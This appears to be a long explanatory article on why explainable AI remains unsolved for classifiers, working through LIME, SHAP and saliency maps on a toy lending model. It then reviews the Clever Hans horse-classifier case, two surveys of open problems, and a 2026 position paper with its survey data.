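# Why explainable AI is still an unsolved problem for classifiers and other pre-generative models

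## What is explainable AI, and how do its main methods work?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make the behaviour and outputs of AI models understandable to people. Researchers built most of its methods for pre-generative models, which output a class, a score or a forecast rather than new text, images or sound. Examples include models that label photographs, rate loan applications or estimate a patient's risk of kidney disease. Longo, Brcic and colleagues (2023) write in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* that the main purpose of an explanation is to make the model comprehensible to its stakeholders, meaning anyone who needs an explanation, such as a developer looking for a bug, a doctor reading a risk score or an applicant who didn't get a loan.

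Explainable AI is needed because many accurate models are black boxes, meaning that people cannot directly follow how they get from input to output. A model can be a black box even when nothing about it is secret. An engineer can print out every weight in a neural network and repeat the calculation herself without understanding any better why it produced that output. Random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, are also hard to follow because she can read any one tree but not the combined effect of a thousand.

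An interpretable model, by contrast, is simple enough that people can follow its reasoning without a separate explanation. Examples include a short decision tree and a points table that a clerk could fill in. A model's size matters as much as its type. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that a linear model, usually the standard example of a readable model, stops being readable when hundreds or thousands of features contribute to each prediction. Meske, Bunde and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, likewise distinguish "interpretable" from "explainable" by whether people can understand the model directly or, as with a neural network, need an explanation to stand in for reasoning they can't follow. An explanation is called post-hoc when a separate method produces it after the model is trained. Nearly all the methods below are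 post-hoc, and most of the field's difficulties come from differences between the explanation and the model.

Programs that explain their reasoning are older than the term "explainable AI". In the 1970s MYCIN, a program that diagnosed bacterial infections from hand-written rules, could already show a doctor how it had reached a diagnosis. Its developers needed this feature because doctors would not take the diagnosis on faith, as van Lent, Fisher and Mancuso (2004) recount in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence System for Small-unit Tactical Behavior*. Meske and colleagues trace the term to a 2002 review of Full Spectrum Command, a training simulation for US Army company commanders, and credit van Lent and colleagues with introducing it formally two years later. After a mission in the simulation, the player could click on any computer-controlled soldier under his command and ask about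 his platoon's behaviour. The ideal was "an easily understood chain of reasoning" from the player's order to what the soldier did. These early programs could display the steps of their inference, but later models learned from data and had no such steps to display. In May 2017 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) launched a research programme on the problem. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe its target as systems that can explain their rationale to a user, convey their strengths and weaknesses, and give an idea of how they will behave in future. The programme ended in 2021, according to Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021).

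### A lender with two conditions

A very small model makes it easier to see what the methods compute. Suppose a lender's model approves an applicant only if she has a steady income and low debt. The model outputs 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and the two conditions give four possible cases.

| Steady income | Low debt | Output |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 |
| yes | no | 0 |
| no | yes | 0 |
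| no | no | 0 |

The table is a global explanation, meaning that it covers the whole model. It is also complete, which is possible only because the model is so small. A local explanation covers one prediction. For example, it might explain why an applicant with a steady income and low debt got her loan.

The most common kind of local explanation is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number meant to measure how much it contributed to the prediction. Computing one requires deciding what counts as a missing feature, because a lender's form has no answer that means "ignore this question". The usual solution is a baseline, a reference input whose values replace the missing ones. In this example, the baseline is an applicant with neither a steady income nor low debt. The lender refuses this applicant, so the explanation has to account for a difference of 1 between the baseline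 prediction and the one being explained.

The most obvious attribution method is to remove one feature at a time. Replacing the approved applicant's income with the baseline's lowers the output from 1 to 0, so steady income scores 1. Replacing only her debt has the same effect, so low debt also scores 1. Each score means that she would lose the loan if that feature alone changed to its baseline value. But the scores add up to 2, and the two features' joint effect is only 1, so the scores can't be read as shares of the outcome.

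### LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues proposed LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method only requires submitting inputs to the model and collecting its outputs, without access to its internals. LIME is based on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may be fairly simple near a single input, just as a winding coastline looks straight over ten metres.

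It starts by redescribing the input in terms a person can understand. A text becomes a list of which words are present. An image becomes a list of patches of similar pixels, called super-pixels, each either visible or greyed out. The model itself may use quite different features, such as numerical word embeddings that mean nothing to a reader.

LIME then perturbs the input. It switches off random selections of words or patches, thousands of times, and runs the model on every altered version. Each version gets a weight according to how close it is to the original, so a text with two words missing counts for more than a text with half its words missing. Finally LIME fits a linear model to the results, with the presence or absence of each word as its inputs and the black box's output as the thing to predict. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. In symbols, LIME looks for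 the simple model $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2 + \Omega(g).$$

Here $x$ is the input, $f$ is the black box, $z$ is an altered version of $x$, and $z'$ is that altered version written as a list of ones and zeros. The weight $\pi_x(z)$ equals $\exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ measures distance and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls as distance grows. The last term, $\Omega(g)$, penalizes complexity. In practice, the method caps the number of words or patches at some $K$, picks the $K$ most useful ones with a standard selection technique, and fits the coefficients to those. With 5,000 altered versions, explaining one prediction of a 1,000-tree random forest took under three seconds on a laptop in 2016. Explaining one prediction of Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

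In the lender example, the approved applicant has only four possible versions, so no sampling is necessary. If all four count equally and the line may have a constant term, the best fit gives steady income and low debt a coefficient of 0.5 each. It scores the approved applicant at 0.75, while the lender gives her 1, because no straight line can reproduce an AND. As $\sigma$ shrinks, the version with neither feature loses influence fastest because it is furthest away, and the coefficients climb from 0.5 towards 1, the same figure as removing one feature at a time gives. The coefficients therefore depend on how "nearby" is defined, even when the lender stays the same.

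Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of their design. An explanation made of image patches cannot show why a model classes sepia-toned photographs as "retro", because no patch is responsible for the tone. And if the model is strongly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, and they suggest estimating it on the altered versions of the input and showing the user the result.

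LIME could expose a bad model that had a good test score. In one example, a classifier trained to tell newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism reached 94% accuracy on posts it had not seen in training. LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. On a new set of web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was 57.3%, not much better than chance. A second version, trained on cleaned-up data, scored lower on the original test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so a developer who compared only the test scores would have chosen the wrong version.

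They also deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. It learned to detect snow. Of 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course, 10 trusted the classifier after seeing ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. Three trusted it after seeing the same pictures with LIME's explanations. The number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25. That rise is large, though some of it may come from seeing the pictures a second time, since no comparison group saw them twice without explanations.

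### SHAP

The trouble with the one-at-a-time scores was that they didn't add up. SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations, starts from the requirement that they should. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the solution from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players who contributed to it together. The features are the players and the prediction is the payoff. The attribution of feature $i$ is

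$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\Bigl[f_{S\cup\{i\}}(x_{S\cup\{i\}}) - f_S(x_S)\Bigr].$$

In the formula, $F$ is the set of all features and $|F|$ is the number of features. $S$ is any group of features that leaves out $i$, and the sum runs over every such group, including the empty one. $f_S(x_S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ have their real values and the rest are absent. The square bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ joins $S$. The fraction in front is a weight. If we add the features one by one in a random order, it is the probability that the features in $S$, and no others, come before $i$. (An exclamation mark is a factorial, so $3!$ is $3\times2\times1$, and $0!$ is 1.) The Shapley value is therefore the average change in output when feature $i$ is added, taken over all possible orders.

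For the lender $F$ has two members, and steady income can join two groups. It can join the empty group, with weight $0!\,1!/2! = 1/2$. The output was 0 for an applicant with neither feature and stays at 0 for one with income alone, so this contributes nothing. Or it can join the group that already contains low debt, with weight $1!\,0!/2! = 1/2$. The output goes from 0 to 1, which contributes $1/2$. The total is

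$$\phi_{\text{income}} = \tfrac12\,(0-0) + \tfrac12\,(1-0) = 0.5,$$

and by the same sum low debt also gets 0.5.

So for the same applicant and rule, removing a feature gives 1, while its Shapley value is 0.5. Both are right because they measure different things. The 1 is the effect of losing the feature while the other stays in place, and the 0.5 is the feature's share of the whole difference between this applicant and the baseline. The two features' shares add up to 1. The lender would refuse her outright if she had no steady income, so the 0.5 does not mean that half the approval would survive without it.

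Lundberg and Lee give a reason for preferring this division to any other. They consider all explanations that consist of a constant plus one number for each feature that is present, and set three conditions. Local accuracy requires the constant and the numbers to add up to the model's output for the given input. Missingness requires an absent feature to get zero. Consistency requires that a feature's number not fall when the model changes, provided the new model depends on that feature at least as much as the old one did, whichever other features are present. Building on earlier results in game theory, they show that only the Shapley values satisfy all three conditions. The one-at-a-time scores fail local accuracy because they give a total of 2 instead of 1. LIME with its usual settings can also fail it, as it did above with its 0.75.

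The theorem holds for a given way of representing absence, and it doesn't say which way to choose. Lundberg and Lee's own choice is to use no single baseline applicant and to average the model's output over the values that the missing features might take, given the ones that are known. The constant is then the average output over everybody, which they call the base value. Suppose half of all applicants have a steady income, half have low debt, and the two are unrelated. The base value is 0.25, because a quarter of applicants have both. Once the steady income is known the expected output rises to 0.5, and once low debt is known as well it is 1. Each feature now gets

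$$\tfrac12\,(0.5-0.25) + \tfrac12\,(1-0.5) = 0.375,$$

and $0.25 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1$, as local accuracy demands. The question behind the number has shifted, from why this applicant fared better than one with nothing in her favour to why she fared better than the average applicant.

The formula is hard to compute exactly in practice because it requires the model's output for every group of features, and 20 features already form more than a million groups. Practitioners therefore use approximations. One method samples some of the groups and fills in the missing values with values from the training data. This treats the features as independent of each other, but in real life features such as income and debt are related.

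Another is Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee derived by noticing that LIME's regression would produce Shapley values if it used the right weights. These weights are largest for versions of the input with almost every feature present or almost every feature absent. They are infinite when all or none of the features are present, which forces the fitted line to pass exactly through the real applicant and the empty one. In the lender example, the two coefficients must therefore add up to 1, and since the rule treats the features alike, each is 0.5. LIME and Kernel SHAP are more alike than their descriptions suggest, because both fit the same kind of line to the same kind of data but weight the data points differently.

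Some models allow a shortcut for computing SHAP values. In a linear model with independent features, a feature's SHAP value is its weight times the difference between its value and its average.

### Gradient saliency maps

Both methods so far use only the model's inputs and outputs. This restriction is unnecessary for a neural network, because calculus gives a direct way to find how the output responds to each input. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used it to make saliency maps, pictures in which the brightness of each pixel shows how strongly the network's output depends on that pixel of the input image.

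Their starting point is the easy case. If the score for a class such as "dog" were a weighted sum of the pixel values, the size of each weight would show how important its pixel was. A deep network's score is nothing like a weighted sum, but close to a particular image $I_0$ a weighted sum approximates it:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b, \qquad w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}.$$

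$S_c(I)$ is the network's score for class $c$ on image $I$, $b$ is a constant, and $w$ is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the score changes as each pixel changes. The map shows the absolute value of each entry of $w$. In a colour image, each pixel has three entries, one per colour channel, and the map uses the largest absolute value. Computing the map takes one backward pass through the network, the same operation that training uses to adjust the weights, so it requires far less computation than LIME's thousands of runs.

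The maps tend to highlight the object. Simonyan and colleagues turned them into bounding boxes and entered a 2013 competition for locating objects in photographs. Their network had been trained only on the name of the object in each picture, yet its error rate was a respectable 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was also trained on the objects' positions.

However, a gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a feature, which can differ from how much the feature contributes to it. The lender's model, for example, might approve anyone whose income is above one threshold and whose debt is below another. An applicant who clears both thresholds comfortably would still get her loan with one pound less income or one pound more debt, so the gradient is zero for both features, even though her approval depends on them. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever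 Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, found the same effect in a network that scores possible moves in the video game Breakout. The gradient was strongest around the ball rather than on it, in the places where the ball would have to be for the predicted score to change most. After enough training, the network dug a tunnel through the side of the wall, as strong players do, but the gradient maps never highlighted the tunnel.

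### Surrogates, counterfactuals and concepts

LIME, SHAP and saliency maps explain one prediction at a time. A global surrogate is an interpretable model trained to imitate the black box, in an attempt to explain the whole model at once. To build one, a developer runs the black box on a large set of inputs, records its outputs, and trains a short decision tree or a small set of rules to reproduce those outputs, whether or not they are correct. The developer then checks how often the surrogate agrees with the black box on inputs that are new to both. In the lender example, a tree that checks only for steady income and low debt agrees every time.

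A tree small enough to read will usually miss some of what a real black box does, and capturing all of it may make the tree as hard to read as the original. Longo and colleagues list keeping such a tree both simple and accurate as an open problem. An experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues illustrates the difficulty of imitating a whole model. They trained small classifiers on product reviews and limited each prediction to at most ten words, so that they knew which words mattered. LIME, which fits one neighbourhood at a time, recovered more than 90% of those words. A rival method that first approximated the entire classifier recovered far fewer, which they attributed to the difficulty of approximating a model with so many features. A high score on such simple models doesn't guarantee one on a deep network.

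Reading a few carefully chosen local explanations can also give a global view of a model, with less effort. Ribeiro and colleagues choose a set that covers as many of the important features as possible without repetition.

A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have changed the model's output. For example, a loan applicant with a steady income and high debt might be told, "If your debt had been low, you would have got the loan." Ribeiro and colleagues ran a similar procedure as a comparison, which deletes the features that contribute most to the predicted class, one at a time, until the prediction changes.

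A concept-based explanation measures how much a model's output depends on each of several familiar ideas, such as stripes or wheels, rather than on pixels or columns of data. Gunning and Aha report that a Charles River Analytics team in DARPA's programme probed the insides of neural networks for user-defined concepts, then systematically included and removed each concept to learn its effect.

### The horse classifier

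The best-known success of these methods involved PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined two classifiers that label the photographs with categories such as "horse", "boat" and "car". One was a deep neural network. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the textures and edges in different areas of a picture and feeds the summary to a linear classifier. The network did clearly better over all twenty categories, with a mean average precision (a standard score out of 100) of 72.12 against 59.99. On horses, the two scored almost the same, with 81.60 for the network and 80.45 for the Fisher vector model.

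To see what the scores depended on, the authors used layer-wise relevance propagation, another attribution method. It starts with the model's output and distributes it backward, layer by layer. Each unit divides the amount it receives among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions, until the whole amount has reached the pixels. The pixel scores add up to the output, following the same additive rule as SHAP, and form a heatmap when laid over the picture.

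The network's heatmaps were bright on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's were bright on a small line of text in the lower left corner. The text was a source tag, a copyright mark that appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Because these tags were distinctive to horse pictures, a model could score well on horses by detecting the tag. The test pictures had the tags too, so testing had not revealed the flaw, which reportedly went unnoticed for almost a decade.

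A bright corner on a heatmap only suggests that a model relies on that part of the image, so the researchers tested whether it did. When they cut the tag out of a horse picture, the Fisher vector model no longer found a horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector model changed its answer from "car" to "horse". These edits are convincing evidence that the tag drove the Fisher vector model's output, even for readers who doubt the heatmap method. Without the heatmap, though, nobody would have known to try them.

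The researchers call this a Clever Hans predictor, after the horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions. The model also recognised boats mainly by the water under them, and it classified an image of a shipwreck on dry land as an aeroplane. The researchers partly blame the small, unvaried training set. The neural network, by contrast, had already been trained on a much larger collection with categories such as "zebra" and "sorrel", which gave it some knowledge of horse-like animals.

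The paper also introduces spectral relevance analysis, which automates part of the slow work of going through heatmaps one by one. The method computes a heatmap for every picture in a category, shrinks the heatmaps to a common size, groups similar ones, and shows a person the groups that are clearly distinct. It found four such groups when applied to the Fisher vector model's heatmaps for horse pictures. One group centred on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other signs of show jumping, and two on the source tag, one for portrait-oriented pictures and one for landscape-oriented pictures.

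The procedure then revealed a fault in the neural network, the classifier that had looked sound. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded the others by repeating the pixels along their edges. In photographs of aircraft, the padding was mostly plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it as a sign of an aeroplane. Its output changed markedly when the researchers padded the pictures differently. They had missed this earlier when they inspected heatmaps for all twenty categories by eye.

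Similar faults have since turned up outside photography. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models*, a review of such cases, lists medical-imaging models that respond to hospital identifiers and scanner properties. A copyright tag is unusually easy to catch because everyone knows it isn't part of a horse. Longo and colleagues warn that attributions for a biological sequence or a set of sensor readings are much harder to interpret, and that even a clear heatmap shows only where the relevant information lies. In their example, a model labels a photograph of a 20-year-old as "young adult" and the heatmap highlights the teeth. The model might be responding to how white the teeth are or to the smile.

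## Which problems do the surveys list, and do they still stand?

Longo and colleagues include the uncertainty about the teeth in a long list of unsolved problems. Meske and colleagues had published a shorter list a few years earlier. Both groups relied on their judgment as specialists, not on new experiments, and both thought the field lacked a way to tell good explanations from bad ones. Evidence from 2026 suggests that it still does, although most respondents to a small survey published that year said explanations had helped them.

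### A note from information systems

Meske and colleagues published a research note, online in 2020 and in print in 2022, for researchers in information systems, the study of how organisations use computing. They argue that these researchers had stopped studying a subject they once knew well. In the 1990s the field's researchers studied how people use explanations from expert systems, which are rule-based programs like MYCIN. They found that users asked for a justification of a recommendation more often than for a trace of the rules behind it, and that novices needed more explanation than experts, and of a different kind. Later work on explaining neural networks was done mostly by computer scientists, who concentrated on methods for developers.

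The note lists five objectives for explainable AI: helping people evaluate a model, improve it, learn from it, justify its decisions and, with the help of the other four, manage it. For evaluation, Meske and colleagues give the example of a model that diagnosed skin tumours partly by looking for a ruler in the photograph. Dermatologists tend to put a ruler next to a lesion only when it worries them, so rulers appeared more often with malignant tumours in the training data. Learning from a model means using its explanations to find correlations that may turn out to be causal.

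These objectives can conflict. A developer looking for a flaw like the ruler wants an explanation that exposes it, while a company that has to justify a decision may prefer one that doesn't. Meske and colleagues also identify five groups of stakeholders, from developers to the people a decision affects, and expect them to want different explanations.

They then list nine criteria for a good explanation. Three concern the method and the model: fidelity (another name for faithfulness), generalizability (the range of models the method can explain), and explanatory power (the range of questions it can answer). Four concern the reader: whether she can understand the explanation (interpretability), whether it helps her do a task (comprehensibility), whether she accepts it (plausibility), and how much effort it takes. The last two are privacy and fairness, meaning that the explanation shouldn't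 leak personal information or serve some groups worse than others.

It's a sensible list, but it gives no way to measure the nine qualities or to trade one against another. Plausibility is the most awkward, because people can accept an explanation that is wrong about the model. Meske and colleagues also say that explanations should convey strong confidence, based on a 2006 study of forecasting software. Users in that study were more willing to accept forecasts that came with long, confident explanations, which helps if the forecast is good but does harm if it is bad.

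The note ends with a table of 14 research questions, seven about how people behave and seven about how to design systems. They include when explanations support or inhibit trust, whether explanations make employees lose or keep their skills, and when a system should volunteer an explanation rather than wait for a request. Another is what "adequate metrics to evaluate AI explanations" would be. Meske and colleagues named nine things a good explanation should have, but left open how to recognise one.

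### Twenty-eight problems

The list by Longo and colleagues is far more detailed. Nineteen researchers from fields including computer science, philosophy, psychology and human-computer interaction wrote it and called it a manifesto. They posted a preprint with 27 problems in October 2023 and published a version with 28 in the journal *Information Fusion* in February 2024. Both versions sort the problems into nine categories.

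| Category | Open problems in the journal version |
|---|---|
| New types of AI | Generative and large language models; distributed and collaborative learning |
| Current methods | Attribution methods; concept-based learning; artefacts in synthesised examples; robustness |
| Use of concepts | The main terms; the link to trustworthiness; what counts as understanding |
| Evaluation | Evaluation by people; a common framework; the limits of studies with people |
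| Human-centred explanations | Explanations people can understand; concept-based explanations; explanations divorced from reality; causes that people can act on |
| Many dimensions | Explanations that also cover safety and fairness; work across disciplines |
| Adjustment | Different stakeholders; different domains; different goals |
| Harm done by XAI | Support that fails or misleads; criteria for proving an explanation wrong; abuse by malicious people; abuse by superintelligent systems |
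| Effects on society | Originality and plagiarism; the right to be forgotten; the power imbalance between individuals and companies |

The journal version adds one problem, distributed and collaborative learning. The 2023 preprint listed generative models and concept-based learning as the "new types of AI". The journal version moves concept-based learning to the category on current methods and puts distributed learning in its place.

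As Longo and colleagues describe them, three of the 28 problems are specific to generative models: how to explain a network with billions of parameters that writes text or makes pictures, who deserves credit for what such a model produces, and how to make a large generative model forget one person's data. A fourth problem, abuse by superintelligent systems, concerns machines that may exist in future. The other 24 apply to models that classify, score or forecast, and several apply especially to them. Longo and colleagues note that researchers have mostly developed XAI methods for classification and regression (predicting a number), so their complaints that current methods are fragile or hard to evaluate are mainly about explanations of pre-generative models. Their list gives no reason to think that the field had solved explanation for classifiers before it met a new difficulty in chatbots.

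Distributed learning can make an ordinary classifier harder to explain without making it larger. Suppose several hospitals train a shared model without pooling their patients' records. Each hospital trains on its own records and sends only updates, which the others combine. The resulting model is hard to explain because an explanation can reveal something about the records. The hospitals also send their updates at different times, so it is hard to trace what the model learned from each hospital. Longo and colleagues suggest that each participant could explain its own updates and share a summary, or that they could all compute an explanation together, using cryptography to keep each one's data hidden.

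Some methods generate a picture of what a network responds to, such as the image that activates one of its neurons most strongly, instead of marking pixels in a real photograph. These synthesised pictures often look distorted, and the picture alone doesn't show whether the distortion comes from the image generator or from what the neuron has learned. One proposed check trains a separate decoder with the same design to reconstruct the original image. If that reconstruction looks clean, the generator probably causes little of the distortion. However, the check requires comparing three pictures each time, and it's hard to apply beyond one family of networks.

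Concept-based methods give explanations in terms of concepts instead of pixels, but most need examples that people have already labelled with those concepts. Such examples may be expensive or may not exist for a given subject. If a network relies on something that nobody thought to label, the explanation will also miss it.

The harms in the eighth category include deliberate deception. In one example, an employer uses a discriminatory model to select job applicants and gives each rejected applicant a borderline plausible explanation to avoid detection. An applicant would find it hard to challenge that explanation without agreed criteria for proving an explanation wrong.

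Longo and colleagues attach suggestions of varying quality to every problem. It would certainly help if writers always defined their terms. Longo and colleagues also propose supplementing small, unrepresentative user studies with virtual participants, which are AI-driven personas that react to explanations in place of people. This is less convincing, because researchers could rely on the personas only if they already knew how real people react, which is what the studies are meant to find out.

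Some sentences in the paper by Longo and colleagues changed meaning between the 2023 preprint and the journal version, so quotations from the journal version need checking against the preprint. The preprint says it is difficult to compare types of explanation to see which works best, but the journal version has "not difficult". In another passage, features that are "hard to grasp for humans" became features "that humans can grasp". The surrounding argument makes sense only with the preprint's wording.

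### The dispute over terms

One of the manifesto's categories is about terminology. Some researchers treat "explainability" and "interpretability" as synonyms, while others consider the difference important. Meske and colleagues use "interpretability" in two senses within a few pages. They define it as a property of a model that people can follow directly, but list it among their nine criteria as a property of an explanation. Longo and colleagues try to avoid both "interpretability" and "transparency" because other writers use them inconsistently. They call a model "ante-hoc explainable" if it is understandable by design. As a result of this inconsistency, two teams can both report an improvement in interpretability when one has built a simpler model and the other has written clearer explanations of a complicated one.

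"Trustworthiness" causes more trouble. Longo and colleagues found that some writers call it the main goal of explainable AI, some call explainable AI one part of it, and others say that explanations change people's beliefs about it. Their own article is also inconsistent. It describes explainability as one of four ethical principles for trustworthy AI and later as one of seven requirements, but the requirement in its list is called transparency.

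Trustworthiness is a property of the model, while trust is an attitude of the person using it, and the difference matters in practice. In the experiment with wolves and huskies, LIME's explanations lowered the students' trust in a bad classifier. That was a good result, but a researcher who counted increased trust as success would have recorded it as a failure.

Philosophers disagree about "understanding" too, and their disagreement affects which methods count as explanations. A global surrogate, such as a short decision tree, that matches its black box in nine cases out of ten is partly false as an account of the whole model. On the traditional view, only a true explanation can give understanding, so the tree can't. Some philosophers allow that even a distorted account can lead to understanding, as a simplified map can help a traveller, and others accept an account with some false parts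 but not one that is false throughout. Longo and colleagues report no consensus on which view suits AI. They add that understanding why a model made one prediction may involve different mental abilities from understanding the whole model. Many users may need neither, and may be content to know which inputs tend to go with which outputs.

Some researchers think defining these terms is futile, impossible, counterproductive or unnecessary. They argue that earlier definitions of explainability have failed and that new ones will too. Longo and colleagues disagree. They want the field to collect the existing uses of each term, compare them, agree on criteria for a good definition, and then settle the meanings "once and for all". They warn that inventing new senses would add to the confusion.

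The sceptics have a point, since the contradictions that Longo and colleagues describe persist after many attempts to define explainability. But even without a universal definition, a researcher can say what a particular explanation is supposed to show, to whom, and what would count as failure. The trouble in the wolf example would come from leaving the goal unstated, which a universal definition would not fix.

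### How much weight the lists can bear

Both publications rest on expert judgement. Longo and colleagues say they brought experts together, but they describe no systematic search of the literature and no vote on what to include. They also don't rank the problems, so a reader can't tell which ones matter most or how many of the 19 authors would have put each one near the top.

Some of these problems are better supported than others. Longo and colleagues say that attributions depend on settings such as the baseline, and the arithmetic in the lender example confirms it. They also worry that AI systems may come to use concepts that nobody could convey to a human, and that explanations would then be comforting stories divorced from reality. This worry may be right, but it is much more speculative, and they support it mainly with argument.

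Researchers also have an interest in concluding that their field needs more research, but they have little reason to exaggerate the faults of their own tools, so admitting such a fault deserves more weight than a general call for further work. For example, Wojciech Samek, one of the 19 who wrote the manifesto, also co-wrote the study that used layer-wise relevance propagation to expose the horse classifier. The manifesto lists that method among those with technical limitations, because users have to adjust its rules to the layer of the network.

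The two lists are not fully independent, because Johannes Schneider of the University of Liechtenstein co-wrote both. He also wrote a 2024 survey of explainability for generative AI, which cites both lists to support the claim that the problem remains unsolved for pre-generative models. He was one of four authors on the first list and one of 19 on the second, so the overlap doesn't discredit them, but the three papers are not three separate confirmations of the claim.

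### A check from 2026

A better test would come from people who worked on neither list, using data from after the lists appeared. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) comes close. None of its ten authors worked on either list, and they cite neither. In the paper, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, they argue that researchers have worked in the wrong order by inventing methods before deciding what an explanation is for and how to test it. This is a position paper, but it draws on an analysis of 617 research papers and a survey of 34 people who had used explanation methods.

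The papers appeared at three large conferences, ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR, between 2023 and 2025. Moshkovitz and colleagues searched the abstracts for "explainable", "interpretable" and the matching nouns. They then used a large language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to select the papers that were mainly about explaining machine-learning models and to answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each one. The questions were about what a paper claims, such as whether it claims to include a user study, and not about the quality of the work.

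By this count, 77% of the papers propose a new method as their main contribution, and only 11% claim to give a formal definition of explainability or interpretability. The survey asked people about a recent project, and many of its questions allowed more than one answer. The table shows the results next to the problems named in the two older lists.

| Problem on the older lists | Among 617 papers | Among 34 people |
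|---|---|---|
| No agreed way to evaluate explanations | 56% claim to test faithfulness; 17% propose a new metric | 15 didn't know how to check an explanation's quality; 8 hadn't evaluated correctness |
| Too few studies with users | 11% claim to include one | 4 ran one |
| Unclear terms and goals | 11% claim a formal definition | no direct question |
| Attributions that depend on settings | no direct question | 9 found it unclear how to choose the settings |
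| Explanations that don't suit their audience | no direct question | 15 found results hard to understand or to explain to end users |
| Users who receive explanations passively | 18% claim to study interactive explanations | 13 had trouble fitting the methods into their work |

The older lists hold up well on these points. Moshkovitz and colleagues still describe as open problems how to define an explanation formally, how to choose the settings of a method such as LIME, and how to build a benchmark of progress that everyone accepts. However, the 2026 data leave much of the manifesto untested, including its points about distributed learning, dishonest employers and the power of companies over individuals.

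The analysis of papers has its own weaknesses. Moshkovitz and colleagues checked the language model by answering 25 of its more than 12,000 questions themselves, chosen at random, and agreed with it 88% of the time. With so few checks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. A 12% error rate would also be as large as the smallest shares in the table, so the 11% for user studies is a rough figure, though it stays between 9% and 11% at all six conferences they examined. In 2025 papers from a computer-vision conference and a language-processing conference, about 19% claimed a user study. They left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where such studies are more common, so the figures describe machine-learning research and not everyone who works on explanation.

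The sample also mixes several kinds of model. By their own description, half of the papers are mainly about models that are interpretable by construction, and only a quarter are mainly about the argument's chief target, post-hoc explanations of black boxes. Some papers cover language models, and the results don't separate classifiers from generative models, so they can't show whether explanation research is better on classifiers than on other models.

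The survey had only 34 respondents, 24 from universities and six from industry, so its results reflect researchers who use explanation methods more than they reflect banks or hospitals. Moshkovitz and colleagues excluded nine other people from the main results because they had used only interpretable models. The 24 respondents who had used feature attribution named 16 techniques. When asked why they had picked their method, 18 of the 34 said that it was easy to use or well documented, 16 said that it was popular, and 10 mentioned rigorous research behind it. Only 18% of the conference papers were mainly about attribution, so most new research is about something other than the tools these respondents used most.

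### The majority who found explanations helpful

The same 34 people were mostly satisfied. Fifteen said the method had helped significantly with their goals, 11 said moderately, and five said slightly. One said it hadn't helped at all, and two called the question not applicable. This is the best evidence in Moshkovitz and colleagues' paper against a pessimistic view of the field.

They caution that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to fill in a survey about them, and that an earlier study, from 2020, found data scientists who were enthusiastic about explanation tools even while misunderstanding and misusing them. Eight respondents had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct. Five of those eight assumed the explanations were correct because they matched what the respondents expected, though an explanation that confirmed a mistaken expectation would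 also feel helpful.

But an explanation can be useful before anyone has shown it to be right. For example, the horse classifier's heatmap only had to prompt the tests that exposed the copyright tag. About half of the respondents wanted explanations for debugging, where such tests are often possible. More than half wanted them to increase trust, and in that case the audience may see only the explanation. The survey doesn't show which of these uses led respondents to say they were satisfied.

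Moshkovitz and colleagues also answer three objections. One is that the field is too young for foundations, because many existing methods are broken and researchers should try others instead of building theory around them. They reply that the foundations they mean are clear goals and tests for future methods, not theorems about current ones.

Another objection is that new methods bring practical benefits quickly, while foundational work takes years. They accept that quick benefits are often attractive, but reply that sound principles would achieve more in the long run. This is their weakest answer, because they give no evidence for that prediction, and their own survey suggests that the quick benefits are real for at least some users. However, they are asking only for a change of priorities, not a halt to new methods.

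The remaining objection is that agreement may emerge from trial and error, as it did in deep learning, where working systems came long before any theory of why they worked. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning researchers could check whether a new image classifier made fewer mistakes than the old one, so they could drop bad ideas without a theory. Explainable AI has no comparable measure. If someone found one, trial and error might work here too, and their case for changing course would be much weaker.

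## Why do different methods explain the same prediction differently?

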